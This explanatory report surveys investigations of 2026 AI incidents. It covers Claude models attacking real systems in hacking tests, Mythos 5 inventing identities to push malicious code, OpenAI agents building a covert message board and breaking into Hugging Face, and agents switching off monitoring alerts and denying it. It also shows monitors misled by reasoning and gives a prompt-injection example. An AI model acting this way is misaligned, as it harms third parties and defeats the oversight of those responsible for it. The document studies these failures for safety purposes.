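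Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. That makes them a good place to look for faults, but without the underlying rate it isn't clear whether most of them contained one or only a few did. The method also picked out known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without hints. This is a useful check, though it shows only that the method can find faults people had already noticed.

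The method can establish what went wrong in a conversation, such as ChatGPT inventing a progress report, but not which reward or training example taught the model to do it. Finding that out still takes the kind of work that traced the goblins. The method also depends on users becoming unhappy. People who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it, so a search for worsening moods would probably have missed most of their conversations.

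## What investigations of AI incidents have explained, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had started giving worse answers. The company published a postmortem in September that traced the problem to three faults in the servers and software that run the models, rather than to any change in the models.

A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, until a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Users whose requests reached the wrong servers tended to stay on them, so the fault affected some people repeatedly and others not at all. Separately, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English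 questions. In a third fault, two parts of the software that picks the next token used different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as most probable, so the most probable token was sometimes excluded from the choices.

Feature attribution or a sparse autoencoder would have been little help, because the same model would have worked normally on a correctly configured machine. Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about.

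### What to record before anything goes wrong

An agent's unexpected behavior can have even more causes, because an agent also has instructions, tools and permissions. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. That instruction and the access to live websites explain the false tip at least as much as anything about the model itself.

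Investigators can consider such causes only if someone has recorded them. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what the robot's sensors detected and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems published in 2021, defined transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. At one user level, the system must be able to explain its most recent action on request, much as MYCIN did when a doctor typed WHY.

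In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapted this approach to agents built on language models. They sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Suppose hidden text on a webpage tricks an agent into sending a user's private information to a stranger. The system factor might be that the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) did not filter its inputs properly. The contextual factor is the malicious page. The cognitive error is the agent's treating the page's text as an instruction. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for a visible flaw in behaviour and do not assume that agents think like people.

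The main benefit of this scheme is that it suggests several repairs. A developer could improve the filter, block the page or train the model differently, and might need to do all three. To find out which factors were present, the paper asks developers, and the companies that deploy their agents, to report some information by default and keep the rest for investigators:

| | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
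|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Every input and output of the model and its scaffolding, including prompts, webpages, written reasoning and actions, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and version, public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Training methods and data, test results, a log of changes for each version, and the means to rerun the model |
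| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Much of this information is private, and companies often delete it. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and that some business customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. If someone discovers the harm two months later, the log may no longer exist.

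Even with a complete log, investigators can only form hypotheses about what caused an incident. In the webpage example, the log would show the malicious text followed by the agent's mistake, but not whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the mistake. To find that out, investigators would have to rerun the agent with the clearer instruction, so the paper recommends that developers keep what they need to reconstruct an incident.

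### Attacks during tests that should have been offline

In September 2026 Anthropic published a detailed investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test gave a model a fictional target and a secret to retrieve from it. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but because of a setup mistake, it did.

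The company had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in one of the transcripts that search missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security firms that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a company's database.

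In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they had reached was simulated, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real systems by mistake. In September, the company said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' own statements.

The researchers took each tool result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only 1% during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the long transcript led it to interpret the results differently.

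Anthropic attributes the incidents to two tendencies it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. These names explain little by themselves, since saying that a model took a harmful action because it was reckless comes close to describing the action again. The experiments are more informative because they show which changes would have prevented the harm.

### Replaying an incident with one thing changed

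In these experiments, the researchers cut off a transcript shortly before a harmful action, edited one thing in it, and had the model continue from there many times. They then counted how often it still took the action. This intervention test is much like TEIRESIAS's rerun of a medical consultation with one new rule, but a language model's output varies, so the result is a rate instead of a single answer.

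The clearest result concerns Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model had written that the company was real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise. The researchers tried three edits:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
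| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Many of these actions only read pages or data. More serious actions, such as changing data, fell from 21% of replays to 2% when the model saw the notice. A statement about permission made a difference, but further proof that the company was real did not. This is a good contrastive explanation of why the model attacked the company instead of leaving it alone. It also suggests the simple precaution of stating in the instructions which systems the model may touch. None of the prompts in the four incidents did this.

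Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In replays, the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but with or without them, it continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of replays. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

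Only an unmistakable statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of replays. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own work followed it. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity makes it more likely to continue, and calls this a momentum effect.

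Replays can also correct a reassuring explanation, such as that a model made an honest mistake and then fixed it. An unnamed research model stopped its attack after coming across the name of a real company, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company name was invented, so the real name did have an effect, though it seldom made the model stop. If every further ten actions gave the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

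The same model's behaviour also depended on whether it was allowed to abandon the task. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the test. When the researchers edited the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without a penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was responsible for the fourth incident, had tried to abandon its test after accidentally breaking its target, but a faulty setup prevented this, and it tried seven more times. The lack of a way to quit is a cause that the developers can easily remove, though it doesn't excuse what the model did to other people's systems.

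Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these tests. Each replay begins with a long record of what the model has already done, so some of the misbehaviour may simply continue the pattern in that record.

Anthropic also looked in training for the origin of biased reasoning but could not find a single root cause. Mild examples appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the reinforcement learning episodes it checked in several models, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not reinforcing them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused bad conduct by writing that a website or program was simulated. Many of these episodes involved flawed tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. More training in good behaviour made biased reasoning less common but did not reveal its source.

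### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, though AISI had switched on internet access deliberately. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

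AISI lists several contributing causes and takes responsibility for some of them. The agent persisted with a difficult task and had open access to the internet. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions.

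In October AISI and Anthropic each published experiments based on the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the exercise for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. According to the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. When they edited the summary to say the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said doing so would harm real people.

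This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model did not realise anyone could get hurt. The people in these replays were simulated, as the model often wrote, which complicates the evidence. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid, and in July it had also concluded that a real maintainer was simulated. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that would call any target simulated is also dangerous outside a simulation.

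Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model attacked in 83% of replays that started just before the attack, but in 13% when the researchers edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. It also reports that once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, or 5% when it saw explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that three other models Anthropic tested in similar conditions attacked in 0% to 13% of replays.

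A warning made a big difference in one set of experiments and none in the other, possibly because of timing. AISI's summary described what the model had already done, so its replays may have begun after the model had committed to a plan, a stage at which Anthropic also found it hard to stop. The wording also differed, with Anthropic's edit warning of harm and AISI's describing the target. Testing both edits at both points would show which difference mattered.

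The two organisations also disagree about whether newer Claude models attacked less often because of better training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, in which case the lower rate would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. However, recognising a test can also make a model more willing to cause harm. In a simulated version of the earlier incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after writing that the situation was simulated. A lower rate of attacks in a simulation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how convincing the simulation was.

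### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Replays work well when one agent's transcript records the whole incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That incident involved many agents and spanned more than two months, so no single agent's transcript records all of it.

The account in OpenAI's technical report begins in May, when an agent in training received a task that was impossible because some files were missing. While looking for another way to complete the task, it left a note in a system it shared with other agents. Other agents later found such notes and began using them as a message board. Agents eventually used it to share ways of reaching the internet, and in July they broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help with their test tasks. OpenAI names four patterns behind the attack: reward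 hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

The company describes this as a rare combination of events, but the events were connected, which made the combination much more likely than if they had been independent. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for workarounds, and the notes made those workarounds easier to find. Some agents also had access to the message board during training, so they could have learned to rely on it.

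An experiment at Anthropic supports the reward-hacking part of the explanation. The company tested eight of its ordinary models in a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of them attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to cheat for rewards attacked in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, though the model came from a different company than the one in the original attack and faced much easier obstacles.

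OpenAI's report also describes human failures. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In June, staff traced a security alert to the same activity and advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the problem in July did not know how significant the messages were, so they had the shared system rebuilt and the tests resumed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents then re-created the message board by another method.

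Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme that counts poor supervision and organisational practices among the causes of an accident. Their own three categories do not clearly cover a decision to let a test continue, though that decision may have mattered as much as anything the models had learned.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the summer's incidents together although they involved different failures. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic connected its tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI's case fits that view, since it noticed the problem only through its general security checks, but OpenAI's fits less well because people there had seen the warning signs and allowed the tests to continue.

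### Cases without a satisfying explanation

*OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a system OpenAI introduced in September 2026 for publishing smaller incidents, along with six new cases. OpenAI's reports explain some incidents more fully than others. For a case involving summaries written during training, the company pointed to rewards for misleading answers. As with the goblins, it identified a particular reward that developers can remove.

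In October OpenAI reported two cases it could not explain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) says that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts from a system that monitors the company's models for misbehaviour. According to ABC News, the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do this, and one later denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but it was also examining whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

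A replay could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could give an agent two versions of the same task, with the alerts getting in the way of the work in only one of them. An agent that was merely persistent should leave the alerts alone in the other version. If it switched them off there too, that would be much more worrying. OpenAI's admission that it had no satisfying explanation is more useful than a label such as "over-persistence" would have been, because it makes clear to other researchers that the question is still open.

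### Written reasoning as evidence

In all these incidents, the agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted, which gave investigators a step-by-step record that most earlier work on neural networks lacked. The record showed that Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and assumed it had permission, and that the research model tested whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. Without these passages, the researchers might not have thought to test reality and permission separately.

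A model does not always write down what influences its actions, and what it does write may be a justification for something it would have done anyway. Answers to direct questions have the same problem. Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5's transcript at many points to ask whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged that it might be in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came with a promise of privacy. The facts were the same in both cases, so the evidence alone did not determine all of the answers.

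Biased reasoning can also mislead the programs that check transcripts for dangerous behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped on the research model's transcript, where the monitor caught the incident mainly because the model had noticed and described the harm it was doing. It therefore makes sense to run a monitor both with and without the written reasoning.

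Anthropic also examined the models' internal states using the natural language autoencoders mentioned earlier. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated, the autoencoders' text suggested that the surroundings were real. The method can produce false descriptions, and the company considers this only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state. The replays are more convincing because they measure what the model does instead of interpreting what it writes or represents.

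OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, so readers can't check the four patterns it describes against what the agents wrote. METR, a research organisation that independently reviewed part of the incident, quoted much more of the reasoning. Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff.

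### Who has to be told the root cause

The companies published these accounts largely by choice. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, is more specific. It calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident, the factors that produced them, and any safeguards that failed.

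Under the code, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, and the final one within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Anthropic changed its mind between July and September, which shows why a first report should not be treated as final. Separate rules in the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report to the authorities of the country where an incident happened. These providers must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps keep a useful replay possible, because investigators can learn little from a replay if the developer has already changed the model.

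The EU rules have two large gaps. Ezell and colleagues, writing about a draft of the code, pointed out that the EU had not said how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information to use. A company could submit a label such as "recklessness" without testing anything. The Act also defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes. AISI found that the incident it investigated caused no real-world harm because a careful maintainer rejected the software code, so a similar near miss at a company might not count as a serious incident.

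Reports to the AI Office also don't have to be public, so outsiders depend on what companies decide to publish. Critics object that these accounts often describe what the model did and call it misaligned without saying which instruction, permission or written principle it violated. Readers then can't tell whether the model ignored a rule or was never given one, and the two problems need different fixes. This makes Anthropic's statement that none of its prompts limited where the model could search one of the most useful in its assessment. AISI's statement that it never told the agent to avoid deceiving people is useful for the same reason.
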